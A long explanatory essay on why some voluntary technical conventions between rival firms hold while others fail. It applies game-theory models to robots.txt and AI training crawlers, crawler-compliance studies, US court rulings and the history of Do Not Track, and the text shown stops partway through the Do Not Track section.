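# Why some voluntary technical conventions spread across rival firms and others, like Do Not Track, died

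## What a voluntary convention between rival firms is

A convention is a shared technical or behavioural rule that competing firms expect one another to follow. The web depends on many of them. For example, rival browsers read the same page format, HTML, and rival search engines check the same small text file, robots.txt, before copying a website. Usually no law requires firms to follow a convention at first, though legislatures have later given some conventions legal force. Firms have followed some conventions for decades and ignored others from the start, including some that an engineer could have implemented in an afternoon.

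Five cases show the range. Robots.txt, in use since 1994, is a text file in which a site owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. Crawlers are programs that automatically visit web pages to index or collect them. Do Not Track was a machine-readable signal that a browser sent to ask websites not to follow the user around the web, but it did not block tracking itself. Its successor, Global Privacy Control, sends a similar request, which California and some other US states require companies to honour. HTTPS is the encrypted form of the protocol that carries web pages, and most site owners adopted it while browser makers put growing pressure on them. Under vulnerability disclosure conventions, a researcher who finds a security flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes later, often after a fixed deadline. Bot disclosure laws require the operators of certain automated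 accounts to reveal that no human is writing.

### Adoption and compliance

Adoption is the share of parties that implement or express a convention, such as the sites that publish a robots.txt file or the browsers that can send a given signal. Compliance is the share of cases in which the receiving party follows the convention. People often quote adoption figures as if they measured compliance. This does little harm for some conventions, such as encryption, which a site owner adopts and complies with in one step by switching it on. But the two figures can differ when one party makes a request and another has to act on it. Every major browser came to offer Do Not Track, but almost no advertising company changed what it did when it received the signal.

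Whether a firm follows a convention it has adopted depends largely on what it would gain by breaking the rule while its rivals keep it. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, offers two simple models of this.

### The coordination problem

In a coordination problem, each firm wants to follow the rule once the others do. For example, two makers of messaging software, Firm A and Firm B, could each rebuild their product around a common message format. In the table, the first number in each cell is Firm A's payoff and the second is Firm B's.

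| | B follows the rule | B ignores it |
|---|---|---|
| **A follows the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 1 |
| **A ignores it** | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B follows the rule, A earns 3 by following and 1 by ignoring, so A follows. The same holds for B. Once both have switched, neither has a reason to leave, so nobody needs to watch or fine them. Getting both to switch is hard because ignoring the rule is also stable: a firm that switches alone pays for a format that nobody else reads. With these payoffs, A gains by switching if it thinks the chance that B will switch is above one in three, since a one-in-three chance of 3 is worth the 1 that A already has. A believable announcement from B may be enough to raise A's estimate above that level.

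A shared format can make rival firms' products more valuable to customers. In the model in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985), a customer pays a basic amount for a product plus an extra amount that grows with the number of people on the same network. If two firms' products are incompatible, each network consists of one firm's customers. If the products work together, both firms' customers belong to the same network. The same costs and tastes can lead to several different outcomes, depending on what customers expect. A firm that they expect to dominate can charge more and does end up dominating.

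The table above treats the firms as equals, but rivals seldom are. Katz and Shapiro found that firms with large networks or good reputations tend to oppose compatibility, even when it would raise the combined welfare of firms and customers. Small or weak firms tend to favour it, sometimes even when it leaves society worse off overall. Suppose one firm has 90 customers and the other has 10. Joining the networks gives the large firm's customers 10 more people to reach and the small firm's customers 90 more, so the large firm loses most of its advantage. The market leader may therefore not face a coordination problem, because it may prefer to have no common format.

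Firms reach compatibility fairly often, and Farrell and Simcoe (2011) describe four ways they do it. Firms can adopt a technology one by one until a common choice emerges, negotiate in a consensus body, follow a leader, or keep different technologies and use converters or support several formats at once.

### The temptation problem

Some rules require a firm to give up something it would rather keep, whatever its rivals do. For example, if two advertising companies agreed to collect less data about the people who see their advertisements, each would earn the most by breaking the agreement while the other kept it.

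| | B keeps the rule | B breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps the rule** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A breaks it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the rule, A earns 5 by breaking it and 3 by keeping it. If B breaks the rule, A earns 1 by breaking it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore breaks the rule whatever B does, and B does the same, so each earns 1 when both could have earned 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and a clearer announcement or a better-written rule would not change the payoffs in the table.

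Repeated dealing can. Suppose the two firms face this choice in every period with no known end, and each keeps the rule until the other breaks it, after which both break it for good. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that a firm puts on the next period: a payoff of 1 next period is worth *d* today, a payoff two periods away is worth *d*², and so on. A firm that keeps the rule for ever expects

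3 + 3*d* + 3*d*² + … = 3 / (1 − *d*).

A firm that breaks it now collects 5 once and 1 in every later period:

5 + *d* + *d*² + … = 5 + *d* / (1 − *d*).

Keeping the rule pays when the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both sides by (1 − *d*) gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4*d*, and therefore

*d* ≥ (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5.

The numerator is the one-off gain from cheating. The denominator is the difference between a firm's payoff in the period when it cheats and its lower payoff in each period afterwards. The 0 that a betrayed firm receives does not affect the result.

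Economists worked out much of this theory for price-fixing agreements, which the authorities want to collapse. *Triggering Inspections* uses the same inequality, in symbols, to describe the logic of a cartel. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, also gives a threshold of 0.5 for two identical firms that share a market at an inflated price. With *n* firms the threshold rises to 1 − 1/*n*, which is 0.67 for three firms and 0.9 for ten, because each firm's share of the joint profit shrinks as the group grows, while a firm that undercuts the rest still captures all of it. Small firms are the most likely to defect. In a market of two, a firm with a fifth of the sales needs a *d* of 0.8 to keep to the agreement. These figures probably overstate the problem for technical conventions, since a company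 that quietly breaks a privacy rule does not take all of its rivals' business.

If *d* reflected only the interest rate, a threshold of 0.5 would correspond to a rate of 100 per cent per period, and nearly any established firm would pass. But the calculation assumes that the other firm notices the breach at once and retaliates. Ivaldi and colleagues set two conditions for retaliation to work: the cheat must lose enough from it, and the firms that carry it out must find it in their own interest to do so. The second condition is awkward for a convention, because abandoning the rule to punish one offender also hurts everyone who kept it. The threat is also weaker when new firms are likely to enter the market, since a firm has less to lose from a price war if entrants will reduce its profits anyway. Passing the threshold only makes cooperation possible. Mutual cheating remains stable at any value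 of *d*, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory does not predict which outcome an industry will settle on.

### When a single firm complies

A rule of thumb covers both problems from the point of view of one firm. The firm complies when

*c* ≤ *b* + *qF*,

where *c* is what compliance costs it, *b* is the benefit it gets from complying even if nobody is checking, *q* is the chance that someone catches and punishes a breach, and *F* is the size of the penalty. *F* need not be a fine. It can be lost customers, a blocked connection or the end of a useful exchange.

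Suppose that following a convention would cost a company $10 million a year in revenue and earn it $2 million in goodwill. A breach has a 5 per cent chance of being caught and punished, which would cost the company $40 million. Then *qF* is $2 million, the right-hand side comes to $4 million, and the company ignores the convention. Raising the chance of punishment to 20 per cent would bring *qF* to $8 million, just enough to make following the convention worthwhile. At 5 per cent, the penalty would have to reach $160 million to have the same effect.

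In a coordination problem, *b* exceeds *c* once enough others have joined, so *q* and *F* hardly matter. In a temptation problem, *c* exceeds *b*, and *qF* has to make up the difference. The repeated game fits the same formula. There, *c* is the 2 that a firm gives up by not cheating this period, *b* is zero, and *F* is the 2 per period that it would lose from the next period onwards, worth 2*d*/(1 − *d*) today. If detection is certain, the threshold for *d* is 0.5, as before. If the other firm notices only one breach in ten, *d* has to be at least 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, so an agreement can fail because breaches are hard to see, even when the firms are patient enough to keep it under certain detection.

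Some scholars of self-regulation think an industry association can change its members' conduct without penalties, by embarrassing laggards in front of their peers, spreading new norms and passing on good practice. King and Lenox tested this view in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, which studied Responsible Care, a programme the US Chemical Manufacturers Association created in 1989, when the industry's reputation was still suffering from the gas leak that killed thousands of people at Bhopal in India. Every member of the association had to sign up. The programme's six codes contained more than 100 management practices, but firms assessed their own progress, no outsider had to check it, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

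King and Lenox tracked the toxic emissions that 3,606 chemical plants reported under US law from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same sector. The firms that joined the programme were on average dirtier than their sectors. After joining, they improved no faster than firms outside it, and in some regressions they improved more slowly. The slower improvement was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the data offer only weak evidence that membership made things worse and no evidence that it helped members reduce their emissions.

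The study measured pollution, which is only indirect evidence of compliance. The codes asked for continuing reductions in waste without giving an amount, so a firm could arguably have complied by using less office paper. Still, the result is about what the rule of thumb predicts for a *q* near zero. The codes' design had another weakness, which was that members gained respectability by joining, whether or not they then cut their emissions. Such a benefit raises adoption but not compliance, because it isn't part of *b*.

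King and Lenox contrast the chemical firms with the operators of US nuclear power plants. The nuclear industry's own institute twice gave its private safety assessments to the government regulator, which ordered a shutdown in one of those cases. Andrew King's later article for the Tuck School of Business, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, also credits the more effective programmes with outside pressure and impartial checks. Competing firms have trouble supplying either by themselves, and antitrust law often limits the penalties they can impose on one another. Firms can also start a code for reasons only loosely related to the harm itself. Jennifer Nash compared the environmental codes of US trade associations and found them only in industries that the public and the government saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control.

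### How the IETF and the W3C work

Firms negotiate many of the web's conventions in standards bodies. The two most important are the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), founded in 1986, which writes specifications for the internet's protocols, and the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which writes them for web pages and browsers.

Anyone can take part in the IETF's work, and participants count as individuals, not as delegates of their employers. The organisation has no membership list, which is one reason it does not vote, as Resnick (2014) explains in *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF*. Working groups look for rough consensus instead. The group has to consider and answer any technical objection, and the chair may then declare rough consensus even if the objector remains unhappy. At meetings, a chair may ask each side to hum to get a sense of the room. Resnick argues that a hundred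 people in favour and five against might fall short of rough consensus if nobody has dealt with the five people's objection. He also complains that in practice working groups had drifted towards something close to majority voting.

The W3C's members are organisations of all sizes from around the world. According to W3C's *Who we are*, it works in the open and makes decisions by consensus, and its finished standards, called Recommendations, require review by the members. Members can file formal objections during the process. Rules that took effect in August 2025 added a stage for refining a working group's charter before the members review it, partly to settle small disputes before they become formal objections (W3C, 2025).

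Neither body can force a firm to adopt its standards. *A Mission Statement for the IETF* (Alvestrand, 2004) defines a standard as an agreed description of how to do a thing if you want to do it, and disclaims any attempt to mandate or police its use. The IETF also tells newcomers that it does not control or "even patrol" the internet. In 2012 the heads of both organisations signed a joint statement that adoption is voluntary and that the market determines whether a standard succeeds (reproduced in *Affirmation of the Modern Paradigm for Standards*, Housley, Mills and colleagues, 2013).

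That arrangement suits a coordination problem well. Alvestrand says the value of a standard lies in interoperability, the ability of different firms' products to work together. Firms that want this mostly need an agreed text and some confidence that the others will use it. A specification helps much less when firms are tempted to cheat. It can raise *q* a little by defining a breach, so that outsiders know what to check for, but the penalty has to come from somewhere else, such as a court, a customer, or a firm that the offender cannot do without.

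## robots.txt and the exchange that kept crawlers obedient

A site owner puts the robots.txt file at a fixed address, such as example.com/robots.txt, where any crawler can find it. The file cannot block crawlers, so it works only if a crawler's operator has programmed the crawler to read and follow it. The big search engines did this for decades, although no law or contract required them to.

### How the file works

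Koster, Illyes and colleagues (2022), in *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, set out the current rules, which people often call RFC 9309 after the document's number in the IETF's publication series. A file consists of groups. Each group starts with one or more user-agent lines, which name the crawlers it addresses. Below them come allow and disallow lines, each giving the beginning of a page address. An asterisk stands for every crawler that no other group names. Here is a short file:

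```
User-agent: *
Disallow: /drafts/
Allow: /drafts/public/

User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

Suppose a crawler called ExampleBot visits a site. It downloads robots.txt and looks for a group of rules under its own name, ignoring case. It finds none, so it uses the group marked with an asterisk. Before fetching an address, it compares the address with the paths in that group and follows the rule with the longest matching path.

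- /about.html matches neither path, so ExampleBot may fetch it.
- /drafts/budget.html matches only the disallow path, so ExampleBot should leave it alone.
- /drafts/public/plan.html matches both. The allow path has 15 characters and the disallow path has 8, so ExampleBot may fetch the page.

If an allow path and a disallow path tie, the allow line applies. The file has a separate group for GPTBot, the crawler that collects training data for OpenAI. That group disallows "/", which matches every address on the site, so GPTBot should fetch nothing except robots.txt itself. A crawler with its own group skips the asterisk group, so if the site owner changed GPTBot's rule to "Disallow: /tmp/", GPTBot could read everything in the drafts folder.

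A crawler may keep a copy of a site's robots.txt file but should not normally rely on it for more than 24 hours. If the server reports that the file does not exist, the crawler may visit the whole site. If the server is broken, the crawler must treat the whole site as off limits, at least for a reasonably long period such as 30 days. Koster and colleagues state that the rules "are not a form of access authorization" and recommend passwords or similar measures for anything private. Anyone can read a robots.txt file, so listing a secret folder there reveals its location.

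### From a mailing list to an internet standard

Martijn Koster, a webmaster whose own site had been struggling under crawler traffic, first proposed robots.txt in 1993. By 30 June 1994, most of the people who wrote crawlers had agreed on a format through a mailing list. The Web Robots Pages' *A Standard for Robot Exclusion* (1994) says the effort began because some crawlers swamped servers with rapid requests, fetched the same files repeatedly, wandered into endless automatically generated pages, or set off scripts with side effects, such as casting votes. It also warns that nobody enforces the standard and that some crawlers may never use it.

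A few days later Koster (1994), in *ANNOUNCE*, reported that most crawlers then in operation already followed the file or would soon. Compliance started high because the people who had to comply had written the rule, and there were few enough of them to fit on one mailing list. The rule also took little work to adopt. Koster (1996), in *Evaluation of the Standard for Robots Exclusion*, explained that the design ruled out changes to existing browsers and servers. A site owner only had to put a text file on the server, and a crawler only had to download one extra file per site. The 1994 document lists one drawback, that only the server's administrator could edit the file, not people who merely published pages on the server.

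No standards body had approved robots.txt. Google's *Formalizing the Robots Exclusion Protocol Specification* (2019) noted that developers had interpreted the rules somewhat differently over 25 years, and Google sought a formal standard. The IETF published one, written by Koster and three Google employees, in September 2022. It added precise syntax and instructions for handling errors and stored copies. This helped with the coordination problem of differing interpretations, but it gave nobody a new way to punish a crawler that ignored the file.

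### Why search engines obeyed

Search engines got pages to list, and websites got visitors from those listings in return. A site owner who found a badly behaved crawler in the server's logs could end the exchange by refusing its requests, and a search engine could end it by dropping the site from its results.

Under the rule of thumb *c* ≤ *b* + *qF*, a search engine's cost of compliance *c* was low. Site owners mostly wanted to keep crawlers away from temporary files, duplicates and endless generated pages, which searchers had little use for. Skipping these pages also saved the engine time and storage, which counts towards *b*. The chance of detection was fairly good, because a server can log every request with the crawler's declared name and network address. A site could also punish one crawler without giving up the convention, unlike a cartel that starts a price war.

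The threat of punishment was probably the weaker reason for crawlers to obey. A small shop that blocked a leading search engine would lose many of its customers and remove only one site from the engine's results. Large engines seem to have obeyed mainly because site owners asked for so little. That would also explain why the convention held for so long with little enforcement.

### What AI training changed

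A company that trains an AI model copies web pages for the model to learn from. The model may later answer questions that would once have sent readers to those sites. A site owner who expects to lose those visits no longer has a reason to admit the crawler, and has reason to exclude it from the whole site, including the best pages, which the AI company wants most. The company therefore has more to lose by obeying robots.txt.

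A site's threat to block a crawler is also weaker against an AI company. A search engine has to keep crawling because old listings go stale. An AI company that has already copied a site's archive can keep using it after the site blocks its crawler, and loses only the new pages. The exchange becomes more like a single transaction, so the prospect of future dealings does little to discourage cheating.

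The designers of robots.txt didn't have this use in mind either. The file can name a crawler and a folder, but it has no line for a purpose such as training. That gap is the background to the shared AI training opt-out announced in October 2026. Google and Apple have worked around the problem by inventing two names that no crawler uses, Google-Extended and Applebot-Extended. A site that disallows one of them is asking the company not to train on pages that its ordinary crawler has collected. The site can't detect a breach of that request from its server logs, because the visit looks the same whatever the company does with the page afterwards.

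Site owners reacted within weeks of OpenAI publishing GPTBot's name in August 2023. In *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, Calvano counted rules for GPTBot on almost 125,000 sites that month and on 578,000 by November. In July 2025, 94 per cent of nearly 13 million websites had a robots.txt file, and almost 21 per cent of the 1,000 most popular sites mentioned GPTBot in theirs.

Some publishers then used the file to bargain with AI companies. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo et al., 2025) tracked the robots.txt files of 40,455 consistently popular sites from October 2022 to October 2024. Between August 2023 and October 2024, 484 of the sites removed their restrictions on GPTBot. Many belonged to publishers that had signed licensing deals with OpenAI, including Condé Nast, Vox Media and Dotdash Meredith. Dotdash Meredith's contract requires OpenAI to link to its sites when it displays relevant information.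 These publishers had replaced the old exchange of pages for visitors with contracts that gave them money, links or both. Individual artists and small forums can rarely negotiate such contracts.

### Which crawlers obeyed in tests

Two university teams tested whether crawlers still follow the file, and their results seem at first to conflict. Kim, Bock and colleagues at Duke University (*Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, 2025) collected traffic logs from 36 of the university's websites over 40 days in February and March 2025. The logs included 130 bots that declared a recognisable name. On one busy site, the team replaced the usual robots.txt file with three increasingly strict versions, each for two weeks. They used January traffic, recorded under the usual file, as the baseline.

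The mildest version called for a 30-second wait between pages. Many sites include such an instruction, although it is not part of RFC 9309. The next version limited most bots to one section of the site, and the strictest barred most bots from every page. For the delay, Kim and colleagues measured the share of gaps between a bot's requests that lasted at least 30 seconds. For the other two versions, they measured the share of requests that went to permitted addresses, including robots.txt itself. A bot that fully obeyed the strictest version would fetch only robots.txt.

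| Type of bot | 30-second delay | One section only | No pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEO crawlers, which gather data on search rankings | 65% | 83% | 64% |
| AI assistants | 91% | 13% | 100% |
| AI search crawlers | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| AI data scrapers | 56% | 35% | 77% |
| Search engine crawlers | 78% | 37% | 19% |
| Headless browsers, which run without a visible window | 4% | 28% | 1% |
| Other, including scraping software and link previews | 49% | 12% | 2% |
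| Average, including types not shown | 62% | 31% | 26% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that bots are less likely to obey stricter rules. The averages fit that conclusion, but there were large differences between bots. Amazon's crawler and Anthropic's ClaudeBot complied fully with both the one-section rule and the total ban. GPTBot scored 63 per cent on the delay, 30 per cent on the one-section rule and 100 per cent on the total ban. Much of the fall in the average comes from generic scraping tools and link-preview bots, many of which never opened robots.txt. The delay figures also overstate obedience, because many slow bots already left 30 seconds between pages before the rule was introduced, and a bot that came only once counted as compliant.

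The low score for search engines is probably misleading too. At the university's request, the team exempted eight bots, including Googlebot and Microsoft's bingbot, from the two stricter versions, apparently to keep the university in search results. Of the five search crawlers with individual scores in the study, four scored 93 per cent or more under the total ban, and the fifth, Yandex's, was exempt. Exempt bots may therefore have pulled the category's average down.

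False names complicate any such measurement, because a bot's operator can type any name into the user-agent field. A scraper that calls itself Googlebot gets the permissions a site gives Google, and Google may get the blame for what the scraper does. To look for impostors, Kim and colleagues checked which network each bot's traffic came from. If at least 90 per cent came from one network, they treated visits from other networks as suspicious. They found signs of spoofing for 18 bots, but the numbers were small: 33 of Googlebot's 9,103 visits, and 381 of the 15,132 from the Chinese search engine Baidu. The university's security tools had probably turned away some impostors, so other sites may see more. The method also misses scrapers that pose as human visitors, because they declare no bot name to check.

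Liu and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, set up two small websites. One site's robots.txt file banned all crawlers, and the other's banned AI crawlers by name. From September 2024 to March 2025, nine AI crawlers visited unprompted, and seven obeyed: Amazonbot, Applebot, ClaudeBot, GPTBot, OpenAI's search crawler OAI-SearchBot, Meta's crawler, and the web archive Common Crawl's CCBot. Bytespider, from TikTok's owner ByteDance, read the file and fetched the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which loads pages for people using ChatGPT, visited once without reading the file.

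In November 2024 the team also asked AI assistants to open the two sites. The tools built into ChatGPT and Meta's assistant obeyed robots.txt, but only one of the 23 outside services that fetched pages for apps in ChatGPT's store did.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from what each team counted. Liu and colleagues looked mostly at crawlers from well-known AI companies and tested whether they obeyed a complete ban. Kim and colleagues averaged over all kinds of bots, gave more weight to the busiest, and included two milder rules. They also changed robots.txt every two weeks, so a crawler with an old copy could break the new rules unintentionally. When both teams tested the same crawler against a complete ban, they usually agreed. Amazonbot, ClaudeBot and GPTBot passed at both universities, and Bytespider failed at both, scoring 3 per cent at Duke. The main exception is Applebot, which obeyed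 in San Diego but scored 4 per cent at Duke, and neither paper explains why.

These tests cover crawler behaviour between September 2024 and March 2025, and some policies have changed since. For example, ChatGPT-User scored 100 per cent under Duke's total ban, but in December 2025 OpenAI removed its promise that ChatGPT-User would follow robots.txt (PPC Land, 2026). Companies now disagree about whether the file applies to such user-triggered fetchers, which load a page in response to a person's request.

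### Who blocks AI crawlers, and what it costs them

In 2026 about half of news and media publishers asked at least one AI crawler to stay away. *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a page run by the news industry standards body IPTC, tracks about 500 publishers. It lists 51 per cent as disallowing none of the AI crawlers it checks for, and 24 per cent as disallowing more than 20. Publishers disallow CCBot most often, at 41 per cent, followed by Bytespider, GPTBot and ClaudeBot at about 38 per cent each. Publishers have more reason than most site owners to protect their text, so the share of all websites that disallow AI crawlers is probably lower.

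Publishers are much less likely to disallow crawlers that might send them readers. Only 1.2 per cent disallow bingbot. OpenAI and Anthropic each run one crawler for training and another for search, and in both cases about half as many publishers disallow the search crawler. For OpenAI, 20 per cent disallow the search crawler and 38 per cent disallow GPTBot, the training crawler. This is what one would expect if site owners still see crawling as an exchange. Part of the gap may be due to familiarity, since Calvano found that site owners are slower to add rules for newer and less well-known crawlers.

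Blocking crawlers can reduce a publisher's traffic. Researchers at Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School studied news publishers that used robots.txt to block AI crawlers. These publishers lost about 7 per cent of their weekly traffic within six weeks, according to PPC Land's account of a version of the study posted in April 2026. The decline appeared in data on people's browsing, so it was not just due to the missing bots. Publishers choose whether to block, and those that do may differ from the rest in other ways, so the estimate depends on how well the comparison accounts for those differences.

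If the figure is about right, AI companies were still sending publishers something of value, directly or indirectly, possibly through AI search. OpenAI states that a site which disallows OAI-SearchBot will not appear in ChatGPT's search answers, though it can still appear as a plain link. A publisher that blocks every AI crawler therefore opts out of these answers as well as training. The potential loss of readers also weakens the threat that sustained the old exchange, because a publisher that would lose 7 per cent of its readers by retaliating may decide to tolerate the crawler.

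Many people who would like to refuse AI crawlers never do. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists recruited through professional networks, who were therefore probably more engaged with the issue than most. Over 97 per cent wanted a way to keep AI crawlers off their sites, but 59 per cent had never heard of robots.txt. After reading a short explanation, 75 per cent of those who had never heard of it said they would probably use it, although 77 per cent doubted that AI companies would respect it.

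Even artists who know about the file often can't edit it, a drawback the 1994 document admitted. Liu and colleagues also examined 1,182 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters used one of eight hosting services. Only the paid version of one service, Wix, let customers edit the file directly, and none of the Wix customers in the sample had done so. Squarespace offered a simple switch for disallowing AI crawlers, and 17 per cent of the artists there had turned it on. Adoption figures for robots.txt are therefore a poor guide to what creators want, because they often reflect the hosting company's default.

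### What courts have said about the file

US courts have recently treated robots.txt as a request with little legal force of its own. In the leading case, Ziff Davis, the publisher of CNET, Mashable and IGN, sued OpenAI over training data. One of its claims was that OpenAI violated section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act when GPTBot copied pages despite robots.txt files that disallowed it. Section 1201 prohibits circumventing a technological measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work.

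Stein, a federal district judge in New York, dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025 in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. Under the statute, a measure controls access if a visitor has to supply some information or go through some process to get in. A crawler can reach the pages by ignoring robots.txt, so Stein compared the file to a "keep off the grass" sign. He added that ignoring a request is not circumvention, which requires something more like decrypting a file or breaking into a computer.

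Ziff Davis tried again, asking to amend its complaint. It alleged that reputable companies set their crawlers to obey robots.txt, and that OpenAI had reconfigured GPTBot to bypass the files after employees found that compliance hindered their work. Stein refused the amendment three days later. He reasoned that, even if all of this was true, robots.txt stops a crawler only if the crawler's maker chooses to obey it, and widespread compliance does not change that.

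In 2007, a federal court in Pennsylvania had ruled the other way, accepting robots.txt as an access control in a dispute over the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Stein pointed out that in that case, a site's robots.txt file did prevent users from seeing the archived pages. The Pennsylvania court had also warned against applying its finding to robots.txt files in general.

Stein's rulings come from a trial court and concern a single statute. He did not decide whether OpenAI infringed copyright by copying the articles, a claim OpenAI had not asked him to dismiss. Goldman, in *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?*, thinks the rulings cast a little doubt on treating the file as a technological "gate" in lawsuits over trespass or unauthorised computer access, and expects that scrapers could usefully cite them. The file has a better chance of being legally binding in Europe.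 EU copyright rules let publishers opt out of data mining in a machine-readable form, and Liu and colleagues note that a draft of the EU's code of practice for AI companies told signatories to follow robots.txt.

Site owners in the United States have had more success with actual barriers. In July 2026 another New York federal judge, Paul Engelmayer, let Reddit pursue section 1201 claims against the scraping company SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity, as MLex's *US judge allows Reddit anti-circumvention claims vs. Perplexity AI, SerpAPI* (2026) reports. The dispute concerned Reddit posts in Google's search results, which Google protects with a system for detecting bots. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit Inc. v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), the court found that such systems and CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that ask visitors to show they are human, qualify as access controls even when people can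 see the same posts freely.

Contract law offers another route. In September 2026, federal judge Trina Thompson found Anthropic bound by Reddit's user agreement, citing an alleged 100,000 visits by the company's bots (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic loses bid to keep Reddit's 5 scraping claims in federal court*). She was deciding which court should hear the case, and her ruling left Reddit free to pursue its five claims in state court.

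## Do Not Track and why advertisers never had to agree

Like robots.txt, Do Not Track was a request that companies could ignore. Site owners could at least offer search engines pages worth listing, but web users had no similar bargain with the advertising networks that tracked them. Few users knew which networks loaded material into the pages they read, so they could hardly reward a network that honored the request or avoid one that ignored it. Networks could also usually earn more from people they could track.

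### The header and the missing reply

When a browser asks a server for a page, it also sends a few lines of information called headers. Do Not Track added one more line, "DNT: 1", which meant the user preferred not to be tracked. "DNT: 0" meant the user allowed tracking, and no line meant the user had expressed no preference. Once someone ticked a box in the browser's settings, the browser sent the line with every request, including requests to other companies that supplied the page's advertisements, images and scripts.

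The specification had a second half. Fielding and Singer (2019), in *Tracking Preference Expression (DNT)*, describe how servers were supposed to answer. Each server would publish a status file at a fixed address, /.well-known/dnt/, and in some cases add a header called Tk to its responses. Both contained a one-letter code for what the server claimed to do. These were the main ones:

| Code | The server's claim |
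|---|---|
| N | It does not use the data for tracking |
| T | It may track the user |
| C | It tracks, and believes the user has already consented |
| P | It does not yet know whether the user has consented, and will not use the data until it does |
| D | It disregards the signal, for reasons given in its privacy policy |

The status file could also name the company responsible for the data, the code of conduct it claimed to follow and an outside auditor. A browser could read the file before loading anything else from that server. A site that depended on tracking could ask a visitor for an exception. If the visitor agreed, the browser would store the exception and send "DNT: 0" to the companies it covered.

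Under these rules, a server with no status file did not implement the protocol, so anyone could have checked which companies took part, but hardly any companies did. Answering brought a company no benefit and exposed it to a new risk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break their public promises, and a company that sent an N but still tracked people would have broken one. Companies that sent nothing avoided this risk because they had made no such promise.

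### From a prototype to a closed working group

The first proposal came in October 2007, when advocacy groups led by the Center for Democracy and Technology asked the FTC to keep a list of the addresses that advertisers used for tracking. People who wanted to limit tracking could download the list, much as Americans could already put their phone numbers on a Do Not Call list. In July 2009 the privacy advocate Christopher Soghoian built a prototype browser plug-in, but it attracted little interest from policymakers or advertisers.

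Tene and Hughes (2014), in *The Promise and Shortcomings of Privacy Multistakeholder Policymaking*, trace the idea's revival to a Senate hearing in July 2010, when the FTC's chairman, Jon Leibowitz, departed from his script to call for an industry-led Do Not Track programme. In a December report, FTC staff criticised self-regulation as too slow. They backed Do Not Track and said that either Congress could establish it by law or industry could do so through "robust, enforceable self-regulation". The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, replied that a government mandate would amount to a government-sponsored ad-blocking programme.

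Browser makers moved quickly. In January 2011, the Mozilla engineer Sid Stamm announced that test builds of Firefox included the header (*Try out the "Do Not Track" HTTP header*, 2011), and Microsoft added it to Internet Explorer 9 in February. By April, Apple had added it to a test version of Safari, according to MacRumors' *Apple Adds 'Do Not Track' Tool to Safari* (2011). Google held back at first, but by 2018 all the major browsers could send the signal.

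The W3C's Tracking Protection Working Group first met in September 2011. It had to write one document on the header and the replies, and another on what a company had to do when it received "DNT: 1". By March 2014 the group had held 105 conference calls, typically 90 minutes long, and eight in-person meetings, most lasting several days. Two of its chairs had left. The W3C closed the group on 17 January 2019 because, in the words of its announcement, "adoption has not proceeded" (Jia, 2019).

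Apple removed the setting from Safari the same year. It explained in its release notes that websites could use the signal to help tell browsers apart, so turning the setting on might have made users slightly easier to track. Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in February 2025 and pointed users to Global Privacy Control instead.

### What counted as tracking

The working group began without an agreed definition of "tracking". At a workshop at Princeton in April 2011, before the group existed, participants hummed to show which of three definitions they preferred: all tracking, only tracking used to target advertisements, or a broad definition with exceptions. They split fairly evenly. One participant later complained to Tene and Hughes that the group was trying to decide who had hummed louder when billions of dollars were at stake.

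Much of the later argument was about how much a company had to alter data before it stopped being personal. Yahoo's Shane Wiley thought it was enough to replace each user's identifier with a scrambled code. Edward Felten of Princeton and Jonathan Mayer, then a Stanford graduate student, objected that someone might still connect the scrambled record to a person. Mayer told Tene and Hughes that the two sides held irreconcilable technical views and that the W3C had no way to determine which was correct.

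The final text defines tracking as collecting data about a person's activity across several contexts, and then keeping, using or sharing the results outside the context where the activity took place. A context is a set of sites and services under the same control. An advertising network is therefore tracking a customer if it records their visit to an online shoe shop and uses that record to choose an advertisement on a news site. The shop itself can remember what the customer looked at there without tracking them.

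Agreement on these words did not lead companies to comply. *Tracking Compliance and Scope* (Doty, West and colleagues, 2019), the companion document, set out practices that a company could claim to follow, and an earlier version had reached the W3C's candidate stage in April 2016. A willing advertising network therefore had a written rule for almost three years before the group closed. The lack of a definition gave reluctant companies a respectable reason to wait in 2012 and 2013, but it can't explain why they kept ignoring the signal afterwards.

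### Internet Explorer's default

On 31 May 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 on Windows 8 would send the Do Not Track signal, "DNT: 1", unless the user changed the setting. Microsoft's *Advancing Consumer Trust and Privacy* (2012) argued that people should have to make a conscious choice to share their data. It also admitted that there was no agreement on how websites should respond to the signal, and that Microsoft's own advertising business did not yet respond to it. It acknowledged that P3P, an earlier W3C privacy standard, had shown how little such efforts achieve when other large firms do not take part.

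Mozilla had rejected the same idea six months earlier, when Stamm (2011) wrote that Firefox would not turn the signal on by default "because then DNT won't work". The working group had also been proceeding on the understanding that browsers would leave it off by default.

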